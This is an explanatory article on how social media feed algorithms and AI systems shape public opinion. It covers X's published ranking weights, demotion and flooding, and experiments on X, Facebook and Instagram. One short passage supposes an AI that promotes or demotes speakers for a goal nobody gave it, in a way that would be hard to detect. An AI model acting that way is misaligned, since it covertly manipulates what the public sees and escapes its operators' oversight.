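# How AI systems can shape public opinion by promoting some voices, silencing others and putting pressure on critics

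## How platforms decide who is heard

Public opinion depends partly on whose arguments people come across. For most of the twentieth century, newspaper editors and broadcasters decided that. On social media, recommender systems, or feed algorithms, now make most of those decisions by choosing and ordering the posts each user sees. Chatbots built on language models, which are AI systems trained on text to write and converse, also affect whose arguments people see. They summarise what people post, answer questions about politics and can publish posts of their own. Whoever controls any of these systems has some power over which speakers find an audience. The measured effects of that power on people's views range from undetectable to several percentage points.

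X, the social network that Elon Musk bought in 2022 when it was called Twitter, is the only major network to have published parts of the code that recommends posts in its feed, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). Most large platforms use the same basic design for their feed algorithms.

### From thousands of posts to one feed

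When a user opens X, the software first collects candidate posts. One component fetches recent posts from accounts the user follows. Another searches the rest of the network for posts that look promising for that user, based on past behaviour. Together they collect a few thousand posts, according to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post whose author went through the code with the help of AI. A post that neither component fetches cannot appear, however well it would have scored.

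A model then predicts what this user would do with each candidate post. X describes it as a transformer (the type of neural network behind modern language models) adapted from the Grok-1 model of Musk's company xAI. It makes about sixty predictions per post, including the chance that the user will like it, reply to it, repost it, copy its link, or mute, block or report its author, and the number of seconds the user will spend on it. What users do with a post is called engagement.

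Next the software multiplies each prediction by a fixed number, its weight, and adds up the results. X published the weights it was using on 13 August 2026, as Antipov reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026). The Space Lab's *X Phoenix Algorithm 2026 Just Revealed What Gets Reach* (2026) gives the main ones: 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 4 for a follow, 5 for a reply and 20 for a copied link. Reports, blocks and mutes have negative weights.

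The software then adjusts the total, mostly by multiplying it. On X, a post from an account the user doesn't follow keeps 75% of its score. An author's second post in the same feed keeps 62.5%, the third about 44%, and so on down to a floor of 25%. Leaving out some smaller corrections, the whole calculation is

score = m × (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …)

where each p is a predicted chance, each w is the weight for that action and m is the product of the multipliers. Finally the software sorts the posts by score. X selects the top 50, runs a last check on whether each may appear at all, and shows 35. Order matters a good deal here, because the average X user sees only 20 to 30 posts a day in the feed, by the figure in Social Media Today's *X Publishes AI-Powered Algorithm Code*.

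### Two posts and one multiplier

In a simplified feed with two posts and two kinds of engagement, a like has a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 10, the same ratio as in X's August figures. A given user has a 10% chance of liking post A and a 1% chance of replying to it. The same user has a 4% chance of liking post B and a 3% chance of replying to it.

- Post A: (0.10 × 1) + (0.01 × 10) = 0.20
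- Post B: (0.04 × 1) + (0.03 × 10) = 0.34

B ranks first because of the weight given to replies, although the user is more than twice as likely to like A. If a reply counted for exactly three likes, the two posts would tie, and with any lower weight A would rank first. People reply to what annoys them as well as to what interests them, so the reply weight partly determines how quarrelsome a feed is.

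Now suppose someone at the platform sets a multiplier of 0.5 on the account that wrote B. B's score drops from 0.34 to 0.17, and A, at 0.20, takes first place. B's text is still online and its link still works. Its author might notice fewer views but would have no way of learning why. Any multiplier below about 0.59 (0.20 divided by 0.34) would also put A first.

Ordinary rules can produce the same drop. If B is its author's second post in the feed and the user doesn't follow that author, X's standard multipliers of 0.625 and 0.75 cut B's score from 0.34 to about 0.16, and B again ranks lower. An author whose audience has shrunk therefore can't tell from that alone whether somebody singled out the account.

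X has made this somewhat easier to check. In August 2026 it began testing a page that shows users any labels that might limit the visibility of their accounts or posts (Hutchinson, *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning*, 2026). Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* reports that the pilot covers a random selection of accounts at least a year old. It also reports that X is keeping private the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks its rules. The page would presumably not show a multiplier that X applied without a label.

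The weights multiply the predicted probability that a user will like or report a post, not the number of likes or reports it has already received. In August a report had a weight of −234, and some people claimed that one report cancels 468 likes. JOPR explains that this is wrong because reports are so rare that their weight has to be large to have any effect. If a user has a 1 in 10,000 chance of reporting a post, the penalty is 0.0234, and a chance of less than 5% that the user will like the post is enough to offset it.

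A change in score also does not produce an equal change in reach, the number of people to whom the platform shows a post. The 2023 version of Twitter's code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers by two to four. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, warned in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* that the gain in reach could be smaller or larger than that, depending on the user and the post, because users' reactions feed back into later rankings. The effect of halving Post B's score likewise depends on the other posts in the feed. Post B drops one place, below A, keeps its place among much weaker posts, and is not shown at all if 35 other posts then outscore it.

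The published numbers also go out of date quickly. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, records that in 2023 a reply counted as much as 27 reposts and a like as much as half a repost, so one reply equalled 54 likes. Mick, a user who reads each release of the code, reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the like weight had risen from 0.5 to 0.708 by early December 2026. Mick also found that X now labels posts designed to attract replies. X says it no longer counts predicted replies in these posts' favour, but Mick could not confirm that the rule was live because one switch was missing from the public code.

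### The levers, and who can pull them

A platform can increase a speaker's reach by multiplying the ranking scores of their posts by more than 1, or by considering those posts for the feeds of people who never asked for them. *Amplification* means giving a speaker or post more reach than a stated baseline would. The usual baseline is a chronological feed, which shows only posts from followed accounts, newest first. This baseline is convenient but not neutral, because it favors whoever posts most often.

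Platforms can suppress speakers, or cut their reach, in more than one way. *Removal* deletes the post or the account, and the speaker generally finds out. *Demotion* ranks a post lower without removing it, often without telling the speaker. Demotion can also be selective and hard to spot. X applies stricter visibility rules to posts from strangers than to posts from followed accounts, so a post can disappear from recommendations while the author's followers still see and answer it as usual.

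*Flooding* means publishing so much other material that people can hardly find the unwelcome speech, even though it stays up. If 10 of the 100 posts on a subject are critical, a reader who picks one at random has a 1 in 10 chance of seeing criticism. If 900 posts of praise or chatter are added, the chance falls to 1 in 100. Flooding used to take a large staff, but software that writes fluent text has made it cheap.

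The last lever is *money*. Platforms share advertising income with some speakers and can stop. Advertisers can leave a publisher, and a rich opponent can sue it. Economic pressure means threatening or cutting a speaker's income, or imposing legal costs, because of what the speaker says. It can silence someone even if the feed treats their posts fairly.

The platform's owner has the most direct access to these levers. For this reason, Räsänen, Lehtonen and colleagues (2026) call platforms "private governors" of public conversation in *Algorithms and Democracy*, a study for the Finnish innovation fund Sitra. States have the next most direct access. *The Mutations of Machine Speech* (Figueroa, 2026) describes the legal scholar Jack Balkin's model of speech regulation as a triangle of states, speakers and digital intermediaries. In what Balkin calls old-school regulation, the state acts on speakers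 directly, for instance by prosecuting a journalist. In new-school regulation, the state pressures or cooperates with the intermediary, and the speaker may see only a company enforcing its terms of service.

Outside groups have no access to the weights, but they can influence the system's inputs by running many accounts, replying to one another, or reporting an opponent in large numbers. X's formula uses each viewer's predicted chance of reporting a post, so a wave of reports doesn't subtract a fixed amount from the post's score. JOPR notes that the reports could still have an effect through moderation or through the data X uses to train the model.

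The AI system itself could also decide who is heard. X already lets Grok make some of the judgements about which posts are spam or break the rules. As long as the system follows its operator's instructions, the operator remains responsible. The case would be different if an AI promoted or demoted speakers to pursue a goal that nobody had given it. This would be hard to detect, because a lowered score looks the same whoever lowered it.

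### Side effect or decision

Much of what feeds do to political speech is unintended. For *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues surveyed 715 X users about their personal values, then compared each user's feed of accounts they had chosen to follow with their algorithmic "For You" feed. Posts that clashed with a user's values were more likely to be amplified into the algorithmic feed than posts that matched them. In Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), the team attributes this to people engaging more with what they disagree with, which the system treats as a sign that they want more of it. The outcome follows from the weights the algorithm uses to rank posts, so nobody at X need have intended it.

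In *Patterns, Models, and Challenges in Online Social Media*, a survey of the research, Di Marco, Bonetti and colleagues (2025) report that a small fraction of posts gets most of the engagement on every platform studied. They suggest that ranking by engagement may reinforce this, since a post that attracts reactions becomes more visible and so attracts more.

It can be hard to tell from outside whether a pattern in what a platform shows is deliberate or a side effect. For the Sitra study, the Behavioural Insights Team, a research consultancy, ran an audit, which tests a system by giving it inputs and measuring what it shows. It set up 24 artificial users aged 18 to 24 on Instagram, TikTok and X in Finland, France and Romania, and its researchers classified 1,719 political posts that appeared in their feeds. Of the posts with a political leaning, 58% were right-wing, 26% left-wing and 16%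 centrist, and the right-wing lead often persisted even when an artificial user showed interest only in the left. Romania was the exception, with feeds full of centrist material, particularly government communications. The overall pattern could arise because a company favoured the right, because there were more right-wing posts to show, or because right-wing posts provoked more replies, and the cause can't be determined from the percentages alone.

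Better evidence that a platform acted deliberately would be a rule that names particular accounts or topics, a change in reach that coincides with a dispute, or testimony from inside the company. Published code is less useful because, as Narayanan's essay points out, it leaves out the trained models and the data on users' behaviour, without which nobody can work out why a given person saw a given post. There is also a middle case, in which a formula favours one side as a side effect, and the company learns this but leaves the formula unchanged. The bias is then hard to keep describing as a side effect.

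### How being seen might change minds

The simplest way to shape opinion is direct persuasion, in which someone reads an argument or a piece of news and changes their view. People have to notice the message, understand it and find it credible, and many won't if they already hold firm opinions on the subject. A feed can show people more of one side's arguments, but it can't improve the arguments themselves.

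Agenda setting is influence over which issues people think are important. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw named the idea in a 1972 paper. They had asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, about the main issues of the 1968 presidential campaign, and the voters' ranking closely matched the amount of space the news media had given each issue. Journalists might have been following their audience, but Shanto Iyengar and Donald Kinder later edited television news bulletins for volunteers and found that viewers came to see the issues they had added as more important. Similarly, a feed that shows more posts about immigration than about hospitals may change which of them a voter has in mind when judging a government, without changing the voter's opinion on either.

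Third, platforms can change what people believe others think. Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann, a German political scientist, argued in 1974 that people fear isolation, watch for signs of which opinions are gaining ground, and keep quiet when they believe they are in the minority. Their silence makes the view look rarer still, which silences more of those who hold it. She called this the spiral of silence. Demotion and flooding can both make a view look rarer than it is. If 100 people are evenly divided, and a feed that makes one side look like a small minority leads a fifth of that side to stop posting, 40 voices remain against 50. That side's visible share falls to 44%, although nobody has changed their mind. The evidence for the mechanism is real but weak. When Jörg Matthes and colleagues pooled 66 studies in 2018, they found a correlation of only about 0.1, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match,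 between believing that others agree and being willing to speak.

### Reading the size of an effect

Researchers mostly report such effects in one of two units. A *percentage point* is the difference between two percentages. If support for a policy rises from 40% to 44%, it has risen by 4 percentage points. It has also risen by 10% of its starting level, and headlines may use that larger figure.

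For answers on a scale, researchers can use the *standard deviation*, which measures how widely answers typically spread around the average. This allows comparison between surveys that use different scales. Affective polarization, for example, is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other. Researchers often ask people to rate both feelings from 0 to 100 and subtract one rating from the other. If the gap averages 50 points with a standard deviation of 25, a change to the feed that narrows the average to 47.5 has an effect of 0.1 standard deviations. If the answers follow the usual bell shape, a shift of that size would move a person from the exact middle of the group to about 54th place in 100.

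Every estimate also has a margin of error, which matters most when the result is close to zero. An estimated effect of 1 point, give or take 3, is compatible with no effect or an effect of 4 points. An estimate of 0.1 points, give or take 0.3, nearly rules out an effect larger than half a point.

A message's effect on a country depends on how many people see it, so it can be smaller than the effect measured in a study. If a message shifts opinion by 4 percentage points among those who see it, and one voter in ten sees it, opinion across the electorate shifts by 0.4 points.

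## Experiments that changed people's feeds

People who choose an algorithmic feed differ from people who choose a chronological one, so comparing their opinions doesn't isolate the effect of the feed. Researchers solve this by assigning feeds at random. With enough participants, the groups are alike in almost everything except the feed, so any difference in opinion that appears afterwards is probably due to the feed. Since 2020, several teams have run such experiments on Facebook, Instagram and X. Removing the algorithm on Facebook and Instagram had no detectable effect on people's political views, while switching it on for X users moved several views by about five percentage points.

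### Seven weeks on X

For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues recruited American X users through the polling company YouGov in July 2023, the summer after Musk bought the platform. X let users choose between an algorithmic feed called "For you", which included posts from strangers, and a chronological feed called "Following". When they joined the study, 76% of participants were on the algorithmic feed, the default, and 24% were on the chronological one. Without X's involvement, the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds with equal odds, paid them a few dollars to stay on it and surveyed them again after about seven weeks. In all, 4,965 people completed both surveys.

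The design contains two experiments, one that switched the algorithm on and one that switched it off. Gauthier and colleagues compared people who moved from the chronological feed to "For you" with people who stayed on the chronological feed, and people who moved the other way with people who stayed on "For you". Only 1,206 participants had started on the chronological feed. Of these, 580 switched and 626 stayed, and all the political effects in the study come from comparing those two groups.

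| | Stayed on chronological feed | Switched to algorithmic feed | Effect of switching on, in points (95% margin) | Effect of switching off, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues Republicans stress | 37.8% | 42.5% | +4.7 (0.7 to 8.7) | +0.9 |
| Calls investigations into Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | +5.5 (0.8 to 10.2) | −1.0 |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | +7.4 (1.8 to 13.0) | −0.8 |
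| Follows a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | +3.7 (0.5 to 7.0) | +0.2 |

The issues in the first row include inflation, immigration and crime. The Trump question was about the criminal investigations under way against him at the time. None of the effects in the last column differs reliably from zero.

The researchers also combined all the questions about policy and current events into one index. Switching the algorithm on moved the index 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, with an uncertainty range of 0.04 to 0.21. In *Does X's Algorithm Push Politics to the Right?*, written for Bocconi University, where Gauthier works, Andrea Costa calls changes of this size "small but meaningful".

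Turning the algorithm on or off had no detectable effect on a combined measure of partisanship and affective polarization, which changed by 0.004 standard deviations when the algorithm came on and by 0.002 when it went off. A participant could therefore come to see the Trump investigations as unacceptable without feeling more Republican or colder towards Democrats. The shifts in opinion seem to have occurred mostly among Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views barely changed, but the sample is too small to test that difference reliably.

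Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) collected reactions from four academics, all of whom thought the study rigorous. Belén Laspra, a philosopher at the University of Oviedo, said the algorithm had changed specific attitudes within existing political identities, and saw no sign that it had converted anyone to another party. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University in Rome, doubted that the feed persuades people directly. He thought the algorithm promotes whatever engages people, which in this setting happened to be conservative content, and that users then change whom they follow.

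### What the algorithm promoted and demoted

Some participants also installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts they would see in each feed. This gave the researchers 268,532 posts from each feed, which they sorted by political leaning and type of author using Llama 3, a language model made by Meta. Posts in the algorithmic feed had far more engagement, averaging 13,212 likes compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed.

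Conservative posts were 2.9 percentage points more common in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological feed, an increase of about a fifth. Liberal posts were 1 point more common, an increase of about 3%. Liberal posts still outnumbered conservative ones by roughly two to one in both feeds, which is unsurprising in a sample with more than twice as many Democrats as Republicans.

The change in news was much larger. Posts from news organisations made up 26.7% of the chronological feed and 11.3% of the algorithmic one. Liberal and conservative outlets both lost more than half their share. Political activists' share rose from 21.5% to 27.3%, and entertainment accounts' share from 42.4% to 51.6%. Celia Díaz Catalán, a sociologist at the Complutense University of Madrid, told Science Media Centre Spain that more radical voices fill the space that traditional media leave. She expected the algorithm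 to amplify conservative voices in other countries too, if they were the loudest there.

Some of the apparent demotion of news could be the loss of the advantage that a chronological feed gives to frequent posters, since news organisations post all day. That would not explain why activists gained.

The tilt towards conservative posts predates 2023. Gauthier and colleagues cite earlier research which found that the algorithm Twitter introduced in 2016, when the company had different owners, also favoured right-wing content.

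### Why switching off did not undo it

Switching the algorithm on moved people to the right, but switching it off had no detectable opposite effect. Among the 3,759 participants who started on the algorithmic feed, those moved to the chronological feed scored 0.017 standard deviations more conservative on the index of political attitudes than those who stayed, a difference well within chance. The reported p-value implies a margin of error of about 0.04 either way, which rules out a move away from conservative positions of more than about 0.03, a quarter of the shift that switching on produced. This group was three times the size of the one that started on the chronological feed, so a shortage of participants can't explain the missing effect.

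Gauthier and colleagues propose that the algorithm can keep influencing people after they switch it off, through the accounts they followed while using it. They collected lists of the accounts followed by 2,387 participants who shared their X usernames. Users who had switched the algorithm on were more likely to follow conservative accounts, particularly those of conservative activists, than users who had stayed on the chronological feed. They were no more likely to follow liberal accounts or news outlets.

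The researchers then looked at what these people would see if they went back to "Following". The share of posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds was 9 percentage points higher, a 60% increase, than in the feeds of people who had never left. This difference did not exist before the experiment.

According to this explanation, someone who has used "For you" for years already follows the accounts that it introduced. Turning the algorithm off removes posts from accounts the person doesn't follow, but posts from those introduced accounts remain and may even take up more of the feed. An experiment that only switches the algorithm off would therefore find little effect, even if the algorithm had strongly shaped that person's views in the past.

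The raw figures are consistent with this but aren't proof of it. After seven weeks on the algorithmic feed, 40.9% of the switchers expressed anti-Zelensky sentiment, compared with 40% to 41% of people who had started on that feed, whichever feed they were then assigned. The switchers' policy priorities also ended up close to those of people who had used the algorithm all along. The match was poorer on the Trump investigations, where the switchers overshot by two or three points.

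The gap between the effects of switching the algorithm on and switching it off could instead reflect differences between the two groups of users. The algorithmic feed was the default, so users on the chronological feed had chosen it. They were slightly older, more often white, more likely to have a degree (63% against 56%) and more likely to use X for serious news. The researchers reweighted each group to match the other on these traits, and the gap remained. They also found that users who resembled chronological users in their measured traits didn't react more strongly to the algorithm than others did.

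Those checks cover only traits that a survey can record. People who dislike having a company choose their posts might also react more sharply to unfamiliar ones, and Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule this out. Randomly assigning feeds to people who have just opened an account would separate the two explanations, since newcomers have not yet chosen a feed or built up a list of accounts they follow.

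Studies that pay people to leave a platform offer some support, but it is indirect because leaving cuts people off from the accounts they follow as well as from the algorithm. Gauthier and colleagues cite an experiment in which deactivating Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarization. In another, around the 2020 election, deactivation lowered participants' reported net votes for Trump, but by too little to meet the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

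### How far the X result reaches

The margins of error in the X study are wide, and the true effect on views of Zelensky could be anywhere from 2 to 13 points. The combined index is the safer result because it doesn't depend on which of many questions happened to show a change, and a shift that large would occur by chance only about 4 times in 1,000. The evidence on followed accounts is weaker. Only 556 of the people who started on the chronological feed shared their usernames, and the rise in following political activists of any kind (2.3 points) falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

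The study also measured attitudes by survey, and participants knew which feed they were using. Gauthier and colleagues told them that the study was about X's feed but not what effects the team was looking for. About 85% said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time, and the researchers observed 89% of those with the browser extension doing so. Roughly 22% of people who took the first survey never took the second. People who had to change feeds dropped out slightly more often than those who didn't (22.7% against 20.9%), but the team's worst-case calculations suggest that this difference didn't produce the result.

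Ramón Salaverría, a professor of journalism at the University of Navarra, told Science Media Centre Spain that a similar effect in other countries was "only a hypothesis" for now. X has also changed its ranking model since the summer of 2023, and the current one is adapted from Grok, so today's feed may not have the same tilt.

Laspra cited a Pew Research Center estimate that about 21% of American adults use X. If all of them had moved by 5.5 points on the Trump investigations, opinion among all adults would have moved by about 1.2 points. This assumption is generous because participants were active users, and occasional users probably react less. The experiment also found the shift only in the minority who had been avoiding the algorithm, so the calculation assumes that the rest had already moved in the same way when they first joined. Laspra also noted that journalists and politicians use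 X heavily and carry its topics into other media, so X could influence which issues people discuss even if they never open it.

### Taking the algorithm away on Facebook and Instagram

The best-known earlier evidence comes from experiments that academics ran with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, around the 2020 US election. For *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved consenting users from the normal algorithmic feed to a reverse-chronological one for three months, starting on 24 September 2020. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less content that was uncivil or contained slurs. Their political attitudes and level of polarization did not detectably change.

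Two other experiments in the same project changed different parts of the feed. One removed reshared posts. Users then saw far less political news and less content from untrustworthy sources, according to Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn't) shape our political views*, but again their opinions did not detectably change.

Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested the idea of the echo chamber, in which people hear mostly from those who agree with them. They found that the median American Facebook user got 50.4% of the posts they saw from friends, pages and groups that shared their political leaning, and 14.7% from sources on the other side. They then demoted everything from like-minded sources in the feeds of some of the experiment's 23,377 participants. The like-minded share of those feeds fell from about 54%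 to 36%, and most of the space went to politically neutral sources rather than opposing ones. The change had no detectable effect on eight measures of attitudes, including affective polarization, views of the candidates and belief in false claims.

Nyhan and colleagues could confidently rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on Facebook. In the X experiment, Gauthier and colleagues found an overall shift of 0.12 and a smaller effect, 0.08, on views of the Trump investigations. The Facebook result therefore makes a large effect very unlikely, but an effect as small as some of those found on X is still possible.

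The results from Meta and X can both be right for other reasons too. All three Meta experiments altered the feeds of people who were already using the platform, so none measured what happens when somebody first encounters the algorithm. The chronological-feed experiment matches the half of the X study that found no effect. Facebook is also much less political than X. Posts about politics made up 6.9% of what the median Facebook user saw, compared with about half of the recorded posts in both feeds on X. Demoting like-minded friends on Facebook therefore mostly means that people see fewer of their holiday photos and less of their family news, which seems unlikely to change anyone's politics. Quattrociocchi also regards the two sets of findings as complementary.

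### The dispute over Meta's emergency changes

The Meta experiments used the company's normal feed for comparison, but that feed was unusual in late 2020. After the election, Meta introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud and other harmful material. Guess and colleagues did not report these changes. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) argued in a letter to *Science*, *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, that the changes affected the study's validity because they altered the comparison group's feed during the experiment.

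Facebook's emergency measures may partly explain why its algorithm appeared to protect people from misinformation. Guess and colleagues found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Using a separate dataset supplied by Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets dropped by about 24% in the algorithmic feed around the time of the measures. If the measures caused that whole drop and it applied throughout the experiment, the share of untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed would normally be only about 22% lower than in the chronological one. This is only a rough bound, since the two teams defined untrustworthy sources differently and the measures did not cover the whole period. Bagchi and colleagues also note that a surge in election rumours could have hidden part of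 the measures' effect, which would then be larger than 24%.

*We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes twelve of the 63 changes. Dean Jackson had helped write a leaked memo for the congressional committee that investigated the 6 January 2021 attack on the US Capitol. One measure was "proportional demotion". If Facebook's software was 40% confident that a post was hate speech or incitement, it cut the post's distribution by 40%. Facebook also demoted posts whose keywords matched claims of voter fraud, and news pages to which it had given a low quality score.

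Facebook withdrew the voter-fraud measure on 30 November and proportional demotion in early December, then brought both back after 6 January. The experiment ran until 23 December, so its comparison group saw feeds ranked by at least two versions of the algorithm.

The dispute is mainly about what people saw in their feeds. Bagchi and colleagues had no new data on attitudes, and suggest only that some of the study's other results might also not hold in a more ordinary period. According to Jackson, Guess and colleagues stand by their process and results, and point out that they had warned against interpreting the results too simply. Their article acknowledged that a different ranking system might have produced different results.

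Bagchi and colleagues also warn that companies don't register changes to their algorithms in advance, as researchers do with their experiments, so a company that knows it is being studied could temporarily improve its feed. They do not accuse Meta of doing this. Nyhan and colleagues report that the lead academics controlled the analysis and the text, received no pay from Meta and could publish whatever they found. But the project's independent observer called the arrangement "independence by permission" because Meta decided whether such research could take place.

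### Moving hostile posts up and down

Researchers can now avoid that problem by changing the feed inside the user's own browser. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues did this on X in the summer of 2024, during the US presidential campaign, for *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024; final version in *Science*, 2025). Participants installed an extension that intercepted their "For You" feed, sent it to a server and showed it in a new order about three seconds later.

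A language model scored each political post for eight features, including hostility towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. The researchers targeted posts that showed at least four, which made up about one in ten of the posts participants saw. After three days of normal use, the extension changed the feeds for a week. In one experiment with 727 people, it moved all of these posts far down the feed for half the group, and exposure to them fell by 91%. In a parallel one with 529 people, it inserted extra ones from other participants' feeds, and exposure rose by 23%. According to Stanford University (2025), the extension removed no posts.

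Before and after the experiment, participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). People who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer than their comparison group, and people who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers found no sign that the effect differed between Democrats and Republicans. Two degrees out of a hundred is a small change, though the researchers equate it to about three years of the slow, long-term decline in warmth between American partisans. The survey came the day after the experiment ended, so the study can't show whether the change would have lasted.

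Each result on its own is only just statistically significant, with a confidence interval of 0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the warming and 0.17 to 4.79 for the cooling. But two separate experiments produced changes in opposite directions, as predicted, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Short questions inside the feed gave similar results, at 3.2 degrees warmer and 2.6 colder.

In the in-feed questions, anger also fell by about 5 points out of 100 for people who saw fewer hostile posts and rose by about 5 for those who saw more. The final survey, which used a coarser five-point scale and asked about the past week, found no reliable change in emotions.

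The interventions had no significant effect on how often people visited X, liked posts or reposted them, though Piccardi and colleagues acknowledge that a larger study might find small effects. When asked whether the extension had affected their experience on X, 74% of participants said they had noticed nothing, and others guessed at changes the researchers had not made. The participants had agreed to an experiment, but a platform could make similar changes without an extension or specific consent, and these results suggest that few users would notice.

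A week of re-ranking changed feelings between the parties, while seven weeks of X's real algorithm did not. The two experiments changed very different things. Switching on X's algorithm showed people more entertainment, more activists and less news, and raised the political share of the feed by only about 4 points. Piccardi and colleagues moved hostile posts and almost nothing else. Their participants also had to have feeds that were at least 5% political, and the study took place during an election campaign. Targeting hostile posts can evidently change feelings that the algorithm's general mix does not.

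Joshua Tucker, who had worked on the Meta experiments, and Jenny Allen welcomed the method in *Science*. *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025), CSMaP's summary of their commentary, notes that companies rarely cooperate with outside experiments, and that even when one does, later changes to the platform may make the findings obsolete.

### Replies, outrage and X's answer

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, a 2025 audit of Twitter's ranking, found that users only slightly preferred the posts the algorithm picked over those in a chronological feed. For political posts, they were less likely to prefer the algorithm's choices, which tended to be angrier and more hostile to the other side. In Twitter's internal tests, people nevertheless spent more time on the algorithmic feed.

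In their August 2026 study, Epstein and colleagues found that X's feed amplified posts that clashed with users' own values, and they tried to explain how this happens. They had collected the feeds in September and October 2024, and they used a language model to label posts for 19 basic values from a standard scheme in psychology, such as tradition, caring and personal security. They then calculated how closely each user's ranking of those values matched the posts, on a scale from −1 (exactly opposite) to 1 (identical).

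Posts from the accounts people had chosen to follow matched their values moderately well (0.30), but the algorithm's selection from those posts tended to go against their values (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). When the team repeated the study, the figure was −0.20 for Democrats and slightly above zero for Republicans, so only the Democrats' result was clearly negative both times.

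Replies may be the cause. The posts people liked and reposted fitted their values. The posts Democrats replied to were slightly opposed to their values (−0.07), while the figure for Republicans was 0.06. Replies made up only 6.8% of all engagement, but the ranking weighted them much more heavily than likes. Epstein and colleagues describe a loop in which each angry reply brings the user more posts of the same kind.

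The evidence for this loop is thin. The engagement data cover one day and contain 961 actions by 149 people with usable labels. If the 6.8% applies to that pool, the finding about replies rests on about 65 actions. The researchers call for a causal test, and Epstein told 404 Media (*X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, 2026) that there might simply be more right-wing content on X for Democrats to run into.

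The gap between the parties may have another cause. According to the study's figures, X's feed held back posts about caring and concern for others, and favoured posts about tradition, security and following rules. If Republicans on average rank those last three values higher than Democrats do, the same bias in everyone's feed would produce a gap even without angry replies.

X did not respond formally, but Nikita Bier, its former head of product, answered in a post on 18 August, the day after the study came out. He agreed that the reply predictor had been the largest cause of "ragebait" (posts designed to provoke). He said that a month earlier X had multiplied the predicted value of a reply by 15 when the post came from a friend, and that this had cut ragebait about tenfold.

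Suppose a user has a 3% chance of replying to a stranger's provocation and a 0.5% chance of replying to a friend's ordinary post. With a reply weight of 5, replies add 0.15 to the stranger's score and 0.025 to the friend's. A 15-fold boost raises the friend's figure to 0.375 while the stranger's stays at 0.15, which is enough to put the friend first if the posts are otherwise equal. The change would help most where friends post often, and a user whose friends rarely post might see as much provocation as before. The weights that X published on 13 August, after the change, still gave a reply ten times the weight of a like.

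Neither 404 Media nor Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* reports any data behind Bier's figure. Engadget's reporter said they saw no improvement in their own feed, but that is one person's impression. Epstein and colleagues collected their feeds almost two years before the change, so their results can't confirm or refute it either. Repeating the collection on today's X would test Bier's claim directly.

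## Raising or lowering chosen accounts on X and TikTok

The experiments described so far changed rules that applied to every speaker. A platform can also give particular speakers more or less reach than its general rules would. Leaks, published code and one owner's hints show that both X and TikTok have done this. The effect of this on opinion is harder to measure. The best evidence comes from an experiment that steered people towards chosen social media creators and moved their policy views by about 0.1 standard deviations.

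### Musk's own account

The best-known case of an account multiplier involves Musk. In February 2023, his post supporting the Philadelphia Eagles in the Super Bowl did worse than a similar one from President Joe Biden. Musk then reportedly had about 80 engineers work on boosting his posts, according to media researchers Graham and Andrejevic (2024). The newsletter Platformer reported at the time that the engineers had multiplied the scores of his posts by 1,000 and later lowered the factor. Musk seemed to confirm the story by posting a picture of a woman labelled "Elon's tweets" force-feeding another labelled "Twitter".

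By chance, researchers were collecting people's feeds during the same two weeks. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025) uses this data to compare the chronological and algorithmic feeds of the same users at the same moment. It matches 188 left-leaning participants with 188 right-leaning ones. Musk's posts appeared in the chronological feeds of 94 of these 376 people and in the algorithmic feeds of 179. Posts from Biden's official account appeared in 74 chronological feeds and 68 algorithmic ones.

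A multiplier would produce a near-doubling like that, but the increase doesn't prove there was one. The Hodgetwins, a pair of conservative commentators, went from 11 feeds to 50, a much larger proportional gain, and nobody has reported a multiplier on their account. Ranking by engagement can evidently produce jumps of this size without one.

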